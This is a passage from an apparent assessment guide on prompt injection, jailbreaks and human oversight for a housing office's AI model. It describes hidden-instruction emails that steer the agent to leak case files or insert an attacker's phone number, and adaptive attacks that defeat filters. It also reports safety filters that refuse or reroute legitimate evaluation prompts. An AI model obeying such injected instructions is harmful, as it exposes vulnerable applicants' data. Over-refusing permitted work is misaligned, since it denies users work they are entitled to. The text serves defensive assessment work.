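Another offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may fit some planted text better. It applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage means harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system. An instruction that makes an agent delete files could meet this definition, but one that only asks for a login name probably would not.

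In the EU, Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to punish unauthorised access only where the offender infringes a security measure. A court would have to decide whether a filter, or a model's trained tendency to ignore instructions in documents, counts as one. The UK's Computer Misuse Act has no such requirement. It applies to anyone who causes a computer to perform a function, intending to get access that they know is unauthorised. The boiler email fits that wording well. Alibaba Cloud could answer that it wanted only to identify abusive traffic and believed it was entitled to ask.

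Data protection law may be the easier route in the EU. A login name, an email address and an IP address can all identify a person, so a company that collects them this way needs a legal basis and has to tell people what it is doing. But a claimant would first have to show that the company received any of this data.

The uncertainty also affects testers. If a tester puts a hidden instruction on a public web page to test the housing assistant, other people's agents may read the page and obey it too. She has permission from the office, the firm and perhaps the developer, but not from the owners of those agents, so she should serve the page from a private test server.

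### Why published defences looked better than they were

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, which shows little about how well it would withstand an attacker who studies it first. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

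One study used automated attacks and a competition with more than 500 participants to test whether models could be steered against their rules. On a selection of scenarios that both tried, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants as a group succeeded in all of them. A test plan that relies only on software will therefore miss attacks that people find.

The attackers had the advantage of a great deal of computing power, and in the tests of filters their software saw the filter's confidence score after every attempt. A stranger who emails the housing office sees only the reply, if there is one. The study therefore shows that the defences can fail, but it can't be used to predict how often attackers will succeed against a particular office.

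### Four kinds of defence and what they cost

Developers can train a model to follow its user's instructions and ignore those in other text it processes. In Nasr and colleagues' study, only 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against one model trained this way, but 96% of attacks adapted to it did.

Newer models show a similar gap. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the developer's published account of how it tested the model), Anthropic reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks, and 0.3% of its attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate rose to 19.5% against Sonnet 5 and from 2.7% to 90.9% against Claude Opus 5. The models were tested without special filters against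 injection.

The card gives no figure for how much this training reduces the model's usefulness. A tester can measure this for the housing office by sending the assistant harmless instructions, such as "please reply in Polish", and counting how many it ignores.

A filter is a separate program, usually another model, that inspects the text coming in or the actions going out. Anthropic's filters on incoming text, which it calls probes, reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.9% to 18.2% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 tasks. In a separate browser test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts without these filters and in none when probes were combined with a filter on actions. Anthropic's testers had developed those attacks against an older model, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the filters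 would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

Filters make a model less useful when they flag harmless text. The filters in Nasr and colleagues' study did this more often than the other defences, and could have caught the subtler attacks only by flagging much more harmless text. Anthropic's results show how many attacks the probes stop but not how many harmless messages they flag, so the software firm should ask for that figure. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can always find another way to say the same thing.

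One safeguard can also weaken another. Fable 5.1 has filters against misuse that pass requests resembling hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, the older model received about 64% of requests, and every successful attack ran on it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filters therefore appear to have made the product easier for outsiders to hijack, but they also determined which requests each model received, so the two models' results are not directly comparable. In the browser test, 8 of the 29 successful attacks did not involve the older model. The blogger paddo (2026) is therefore right about the coding tests but not the browser test when writing, in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the older model.

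In October 2025, Meta proposed a "Rule of Two", under which an agent that works without human approval should have no more than two of three properties: it reads text from untrusted sources, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or send information out. The housing assistant has all three, so under this rule it should not work without human approval.

David C recommends a related principle from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, this would prevent the assistant from opening any file while it handled mail from strangers. Strangers send 24,000 of the office's 50,000 emails a year, and caseworkers would have to look up the answers to all of those themselves.

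The first two rules from the STPA exercise are a milder version, and when they are enforced, the stranger gains nothing from the boiler email. This protection has no attack success rate in the usual sense, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. A tester checks it by trying to get a forbidden request past the wrapper.

The rules leave one gap that she should test. An attacker could forge Ms Okafor's email address and hide an instruction to put a false telephone number in the reply. Ms Okafor would then receive a genuine email from the housing office asking her to ring the attacker's number. The rules would not prevent this, because no file leaks and the reply goes to the right person. The firm could close the gap by limiting the telephone numbers the assistant can include to a fixed list.

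**Separating trusted from untrusted text.** CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program setting out the steps. The second reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values such as a date. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks every tool request against written policies.

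If a caseworker asks CaMeL to answer the boiler email, the first model writes the plan before any model reads the email. The plan contains no step that opens Ms Okafor's file, and the hidden line can't add one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox, which limits the programs and network connections an agent may use. If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message based on where the data came from.

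On AgentDojo, a set of office-like tasks with planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Its guarantees are only as good as the policies people write, and they don't stop an email from containing lies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the version of Python used for the plans, because some features make it hard to prove where information will flow, and proposes a simpler language built for the purpose.

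CaMeL suits the housing office less well than one would expect from its test results. Much of the assistant's work is to do what an applicant's email asks, so the first model can't write the whole plan in advance. The firm could get part of the benefit by having the second model choose from a short menu, such as "date of next decision" or "missing document", and having ordinary code carry out the choice. A hidden instruction could then at most cause a wrong choice from the menu. Applicants with unusual questions would have to wait for a caseworker.

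| Defence | Measured protection | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Against Sonnet 5, 0.3% of attempts succeeded with the older attacker and 19.5% with the stronger one | Not reported; may ignore legitimate requests in a document |
| Filters | Against Opus 5, successes fell from 90.9% to 18.2% of attempts | False alarms, at a rate the card does not give |
| Limits on combinations | No success rate; blocks the listed actions whatever the model writes | Up to 24,000 emails a year that need a caseworker, if applied strictly |
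| Separation (CaMeL) | Blocks actions that break its written policies | 77% of tasks completed instead of 84%, and nearly three times the tokens |

As with backdoors, a small firm should begin with the limits, which are cheap and stay the same when the developer replaces the model. It can add the developer's filters to reduce the number of attacks that reach those limits. Nasr and colleagues also think filters are worth having against careless or opportunistic attackers, although they got past every filter they tested.

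### Rates for current models

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of attacks that people submitted in its public competitions. The version in the September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks meant to make an agent leak private data, destroy files or transfer money. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The 15-attempt rate was 4.8% for Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

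Models have improved a great deal in a year. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of series of ten and 63% of series of a hundred. For some rivals, the rate reached 92%. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

Changes to the benchmark also affect the measured rate. In July, when the rate for Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts, The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%. A supplier who quotes a rate should therefore also state the model version, the date of the attack set, the number of attempts and whether the filters were on.

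Shade's much higher rates come from an attacker that practised on the same tasks used in the test. Anthropic considers this unrealistic, because real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk discovery if they try repeatedly. That is fair for a product built for one customer, but the housing assistant's maker sells the same product to other councils. Someone with access to another council's copy could practise there for weeks before emailing the office.

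Repeated attempts against the office itself would leave traces. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool requests, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and will cause failed requests while doing so. If the housing office's model refused several requests from one sender for other people's files, that would be a good reason to look at the messages, and the tester can check whether anyone does.

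### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak test needs a definition of success before it starts, because people use "jailbreak" both for getting a model to break a minor rule and for getting it to give expert help with a weapon. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. The housing office cares more about the software firm's own limits than about either kind of jailbreak. One of those limits is that the assistant must not rank applicants by urgency, because ranking would make the system high-risk. If a caseworker can get the assistant to rank applicants with two sentences, the firm has to treat that as foreseeable misuse.

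Attackers often succeed over a longer conversation where a single request fails. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools, in which the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) evaluates fixed jailbreaks and conversations separately.

Expert testers now need hours rather than minutes to get past a model's safeguards on the topics developers guard most closely. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts had taken about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works for many different harmful requests, in one model. They needed more than seven hours for a model released six months later, but had still found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. Needing seven hours is a serious obstacle for a curious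 teenager but only a minor one for a criminal group, and the figure doesn't apply to topics with lighter protection.

Much of the improvement comes from filters around the model. According to the September card, the model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of plainly malicious coding requests without these filters, so about one in ten succeeded with no jailbreak. It helped with 98.4% of legitimate requests about security.

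The filters can interfere with harmless work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company set Fable 5's safeguards cautiously to release it sooner. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught innocent requests. In Anthropic's own benchmark table, paddo found that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, than the same model with fewer safeguards, although the affected tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Filters also take computing power, though less than they used to. Anthropic put the extra computation at about 24% for a research version in January 2025 and about 1% for a successor a year later.

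*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. A tester of the housing assistant should therefore ask for a record of which model answered each request, so that she does not report a rate for a model that never processed her emails.

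### Safeguards on published weights

Anyone who downloads published weights can run the model without the developer's filters and fine-tune away its refusals, as a thief could with stolen weights. A licence can forbid this, but the developer cannot see who does it.

Developers can try to leave the dangerous knowledge out instead. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot published the weights in November.

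The small effect is plausible, because a model that programs well and understands how software fails can work out much about attacks without having read about them. Filtering training data seems to work better for knowledge that depends on particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their general abilities and resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. But they could still use the information when it was in the prompt, so an agent that can search the web may recover much of what the developer removed.

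Moonshot's measure still makes misuse harder, since an attacker who wants to restore the lost ability has to find attack material and train the model on it. But an evaluation that tests only the published version will understate the danger. If an open model falls under Article 55, its developer should also test a copy that specialists have fine-tuned for attacks, because a capable attacker would make one.

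If the software firm moves the housing assistant to a downloaded model, it has to supply and test its own filters. Strangers can then practise attacks on their own copies of the model without stealing anything, and the office won't see their failed attempts. The rules in the wrapper would still apply if the firm carries them over and the tester checks them again.

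## Examining how staff approve actions, report flaws and respond to incidents

The fourth rule for the housing office's assistant sends every unusual request for a file to a caseworker. If an attacker's email results in such a request, the caseworker is the last protection, and no test of the model or the wrapper shows how well she checks requests. So after the technical tests, the assessor spends some days in the office interviewing staff, reading logs, watching people work and running a drill.

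An assessor can organise her visit around four conditions for effective oversight, which the Social Science Research Council summarises from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. People must know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and step in before a small error grows. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers and finds that much of the oversight happens before an agent starts, when people restrict what it may do or plan the task with it. The assessor will miss this earlier oversight if she watches only the approval screen.

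Interviews are a poor guide to whether people would notice an attack. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people use a secretly compromised agent for realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate. Three quarters of participants felt confident they could spot AI risks. Only 8.6% of participants noticed the attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly.

### How often people catch a bad action

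Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its users to approve commands before it runs them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

The company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

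Anthropic was testing its own product and had a decision to defend, and the testers weren't risking their own files. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest. But the catch rate was so low that more careful testers could have caught several times as many commands and still missed most of them.

A longer study, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. It covered 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, but the study did not measure its quality directly.

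Frequent approval requests make people review less carefully, because nearly all the requests are harmless and people learn that clicking "yes" has no consequences. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

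Better information helps staff judge an agent's requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a report and then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the report. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

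| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

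Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The final change, from the log to the single statement, may have made no difference, since its estimated effect ranges from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 4. The volunteers also did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because half the requests they saw were unsafe. A caseworker may see one bad draft in a thousand, so the office should expect a catch rate closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

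### Fewer prompts, fixed limits and automatic checks

An agent can ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of individual requests, so they seem to read the plans, though many rejections may reflect taste rather than danger. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four oversight arrangements with 48 participants. With plan-based oversight, agents took fewer problematic actions, but people's ability to stop those that still occurred did not improve as much.

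Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated where in a task a check would save the most time. With these checks, tasks took 13.54% less time than with a single check at the end, and 81% of the 48 participants preferred the extra checks. However, the researchers placed the checks to save time, and an attacker's instruction may arrive at a different point in the task.

Another option is to set limits in advance, and it matters a great deal who sets them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group wrote its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked about 40% of the excess actions, compared with about 60% for people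 who had to approve or reject each action. The group blocked fewer because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask", and participants usually agreed when the assistant asked.

Some of those actions were harmless, such as ringing the airport to confirm a flight. The comparison is also not fully random, because the last participants to join were all placed in the rule-writing group. But a rule that requires the assistant to ask first postpones the decision until the person is busy. The first two rules for the housing assistant avoid this because the software firm enforces them in code, so caseworkers cannot override them.

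Automatic checks avoid the fatigue of human review but still make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version in which a second model checks the agent's actions, seeing only the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. The company removes the agent's explanations and the text it has read so that neither can mislead the checker. This version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

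This design suits the housing office less well than it suits a programmer, because no caseworker has given an instruction when the assistant answers a routine email. The only request comes from a stranger, whose text the checker is not supposed to trust. The software firm would have to give the checker the office's written rules to compare with each action. For a small office, the sensible order is to set fixed limits first, then add an automatic check, and keep staff approval for the few cases that depend on a judgement about people, such as whether a support worker really acts for Ms Okafor.

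### Measuring approval at the housing office

If caseworkers approve everything an assistant proposes, it is in effect acting without human oversight, even if the rules require approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore calls for evidence of how long approvals take, how often people edit or reject proposals, and what they see on screen. It also recommends planting wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect.

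The time before an approval can include waiting as well as review. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell, so the code was probably spending longer in a queue and getting less attention. The office's log should therefore record both when a caseworker opens a draft and when she approves it.

The software firm could plant five wrong drafts per caseworker over three months, such as a reply to a landlord that quotes a medical report. The wrapper would block these drafts even if the caseworker approved them. If the twelve caseworkers stop 24 of the 60, the office knows that its fourth rule fails to stop more than half of such errors. Five drafts are too few to judge any one person. The manager should tell staff about the planted drafts and should not punish anyone for missing one, since people who fear blame will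 also hide real mistakes.

The assessor should also sit beside a caseworker on a busy afternoon. The assessor may see that staff approve drafts from the preview without opening them, or that the office shares one login, which would make the log's figures for individuals useless. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals. Both take little effort in an office of twelve.

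### How organisations test their own products

The office also depends on testing by the software firm and the developer, and pressure inside those companies can distort that testing. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming generative AI in China, including company testers, contractors and university researchers. They coded the transcripts and grouped the obstacles to red teaming into three kinds.

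Testers met resistance within organizations. Testing usually began after developers had built the product, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding meant expensive changes. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defenders should win. Another team found that it could pause the sensors of a weather prediction system, and its leaders ordered the attacks to stop.

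A company practising what the paper calls mediocracy does the minimum that a regulator might check. One tester received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the model produce them. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant, because regulators would go after the worst. The remaining obstacle is inertia, which affects testers who work closely with the developers. These testers know how the developers trained the model and tend to look for faults where the developers have already looked.

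Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and most of their work concerned harmful content rather than agents with tools. Their accounts still help an assessor decide what to request. She can compare a tester's first draft with the final report, ask which findings delayed a release, and find out who was on the team, since in one project six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

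Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming has become too narrow. It began in the military as a way to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out, but AI companies mostly use it to look for flaws in a finished model. Majumdar and colleagues want it to cover seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement, and to start by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. The paper does not test whether this wider approach finds more problems.

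The best argument for model tests is that they are the part of this work that people can repeat and compare, so they can measure the effect of a repair in a way that a discussion among lawyers, managers and caseworkers cannot. When Apollo Research tested Claude Code's automatic check, it gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and kept another back. After the repair, the check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

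Majumdar and colleagues accept part of this reply, since they recommend pairing red teaming with structured testing and say that much of what is called red teaming could be automated. Each method finds different faults. Attack tests that the firm repeats after every model update will show whether the assistant has become easier to steer, but not that a stranger can ask a caseworker to change Ms Okafor's email address. A caseworker might quickly mention that flaw if asked how the system could go wrong.

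### Who receives a flaw report and who can repair the fault

Suppose a caseworker notices that the assistant obeys emails formatted like messages from the manager. She needs to report this to a single named person who has the authority to act the same day. The office can switch off automatic replies. The software firm can tighten the wrapper, add a filter or move to another model. Only the developer can retrain a hosted model, but if the firm runs a downloaded model, it can fine-tune that model itself.

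The firm should keep the matter open after forwarding the report, because the developer may take months, decide that the flaw is too minor to fix, or only make it rarer. Meanwhile, the firm can limit the damage with its own rules. Its report should give the model version, the exact input with applicants' details removed, the number of attempts and the tool requests that followed. Without these, the developer may be unable to reproduce a fault that appears once in twenty tries. After the repair, the firm repeats the same attempts to test it.

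Majumdar and colleagues support disclosure centres that would use tags to route such reports to other affected companies. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to everything tagged "Llama 3.3". Until the firm can rely on such a centre, it has to warn its other council customers itself. It should also accept reports from outside testers, who need the legal promises described earlier.

### Deadlines after an incident

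Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to a national authority. These include death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A leaked case file might count as such a breach. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on the reporting duty, and AI CERTs, a certification company, lists the deadlines for reporting.

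| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Organisation responsible for the data | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
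| California's frontier AI law | Developer of a frontier model | State authorities | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | State authorities | 72 hours |

The AI Office is the European Commission's supervisor for AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this year's amendments give it sole supervision of systems whose provider, or the provider's corporate group, also made the underlying model. If the developer sold a finished housing assistant, its incident reports would go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The Code of Practice spells out the Article 55 duty for developers that sign it. They commit to tracking, documenting, reporting and correcting serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

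The data protection deadline matters most for the housing office. It already applies, whether or not the assistant is high-risk. The office must notify the authority unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must tell the applicant if the risk to her is high. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 hours to 96, so the office's lawyer should check which figure is current. The two American laws concern severe incidents at the largest developers and would not cover a misdirected letter.

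Reporting deadlines generally start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. An office that never looks for misdirected replies can therefore meet every deadline while applicants remain in danger. Under the AI Act, an office that uses a high-risk system has to inform the provider of an incident immediately. If an assistant is exempt from this rule, the firm's contract should require the same.

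A drill shows whether these procedures work. At four o'clock on a Friday, the assessor has someone phone, posing as a charity, to say that it has received Ms Okafor's test file. The assessor times how long it takes for someone to accept responsibility and for someone who knows the system to take control of it. She also checks whether anyone saves the logs before restarting the assistant, and how many more emails the assistant sends in the meantime. Alerts need the same test, since one preceded the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

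### Questions for the housing office

The assessor should put these questions to the manager and the caseworkers separately, and check the answers against the logs.

| Question | An answer that should worry her |
|---|---|
| How many drafts did you reject last month, and why? | "None", or nobody knows |
| What do you see before you approve a reply? | Only the text of the draft |
| Who can stop the assistant on a Friday evening? | The software firm, from Monday |
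| What happened to the last flaw that somebody reported? | "We passed it on", or nobody has ever reported one |
| Which model wrote this reply? | The supplier would have to look into it |
| How would you tell Ms Okafor about a leak? | "We would email her" |

The last answer would satisfy many written procedures, but if her former partner still reads that mailbox, the warning would tell him that someone else has her new address. The office needs to record a safe telephone number for her before anything goes wrong.

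## Measuring attack success and judging the remaining risk

Suppose the software firm has added its rules, and the tester has sent 300 hostile emails to the test copy of the housing office's assistant without extracting any files. The manager wants to know whether the assistant is ready for real mail. The tester can estimate how often an attack might still work, but whether the office should accept that risk is a separate question.

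### Rates per attempt and per task

The attack success rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The rate per task is the share of tasks in which at least one attempt succeeded. If a tester makes 25 attempts at each of 40 tasks and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per task is also 5% if every attempt succeeded on two tasks and none did on the others, but it is 100% if at least one attempt succeeded on every task.

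When each attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack that works 1% of the time therefore succeeds at least once in 100 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Published comparisons often mix the two rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each request, while the older one had a single scored answer. A 1% chance of success on each try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each with the randomness set high, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that counted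 as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

### When attempts are not independent

Real success rates usually climb more slowly than the formula predicts. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which was operating a computer through its screen, come from VentureBeat.

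| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |

The likely reason is that an average hides large differences between tasks. Attacks succeed quickly on some tasks and almost never on others, so further attempts add little once the easy tasks have been broken. In an extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could come from a hundred tasks if attacks always succeed on one and never on the rest. A hundred attempts at a randomly chosen task would then have a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of the 63% expected if each attempt had an independent 1% chance.

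Independence can also fail in the attacker's favour, because someone who studies each refusal and rewrites the email will succeed more often than the formula predicts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can also send one successful email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Wording that works against one council's copy of the housing assistant could likewise work against every other copy in the same afternoon.

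### What a clean test can rule out

If attacks on a system have a true success rate of 1%, 300 independent attempts will all fail about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is 0.049. A tester who sees no successes in 300 attempts therefore can't rule out a rate of almost 1%. As a rule of thumb, after n attempts with no success, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that no attack had worked against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By this rule, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

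The housing office gets about 2,000 emails a month from strangers, nearly all of them honest. If all 2,000 were attacks, a 1% success rate would produce about 20 successes. The actual risk depends on how many are hostile, and testing the assistant cannot measure that number.

| Hostile emails in a month | Chance of at least one success at 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
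| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 2,000 | nearly 100% | 86% |

One patient attacker could send 100 emails in a month, about three a day, and staff might not notice them among the rest. The tester would need 3,000 attempts with no successes to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, and 6,000 to bring it down to 0.05%. A script can send that many, but 6,000 copies of the same hidden instruction would test only one attack.

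### How test results mislead

The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, showed early on how much an attack's success rate depends on the attacker. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its January 2025 tests on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack in AgentDojo, the set of office-like tasks, succeeded 11% of the time. Institute staff and British colleagues then developed new attacks on some of the tasks in one AgentDojo environment and tried them on the remaining tasks there, where they succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target.

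The institute then repeated attacks on five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. This average doesn't reflect how widely the tasks differed in harm. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. A low success rate on the ransom task could matter more than a high rate on the harmless email.

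The model in those tests is long out of date, but newer tests raise the same difficulties. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Participants made 271,588 attempts and, after seeing the replies, submitted 67,634 for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. A supplier could truthfully quote the success rate as 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

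Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose which scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results, so small differences between models mean little. The attackers also saw the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-message attacks rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

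CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. The housing office's tester should therefore start with attacks that have beaten the most resistant models. Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so new attacks keep appearing.

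Benchmarks built from such competitions can be unfair to the models attacked in them, because participants tailored their attacks to those models. Anthropic therefore leaves such models out of its September comparison. An overall score can also hide the result that matters to a buyer. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen and in 0.0% when it used tools. The housing assistant uses tools, so the second figure is more relevant. Comparing developers is even harder, because they use different injection tests, as VentureBeat found when it compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

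Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, distort the rate as well. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation:

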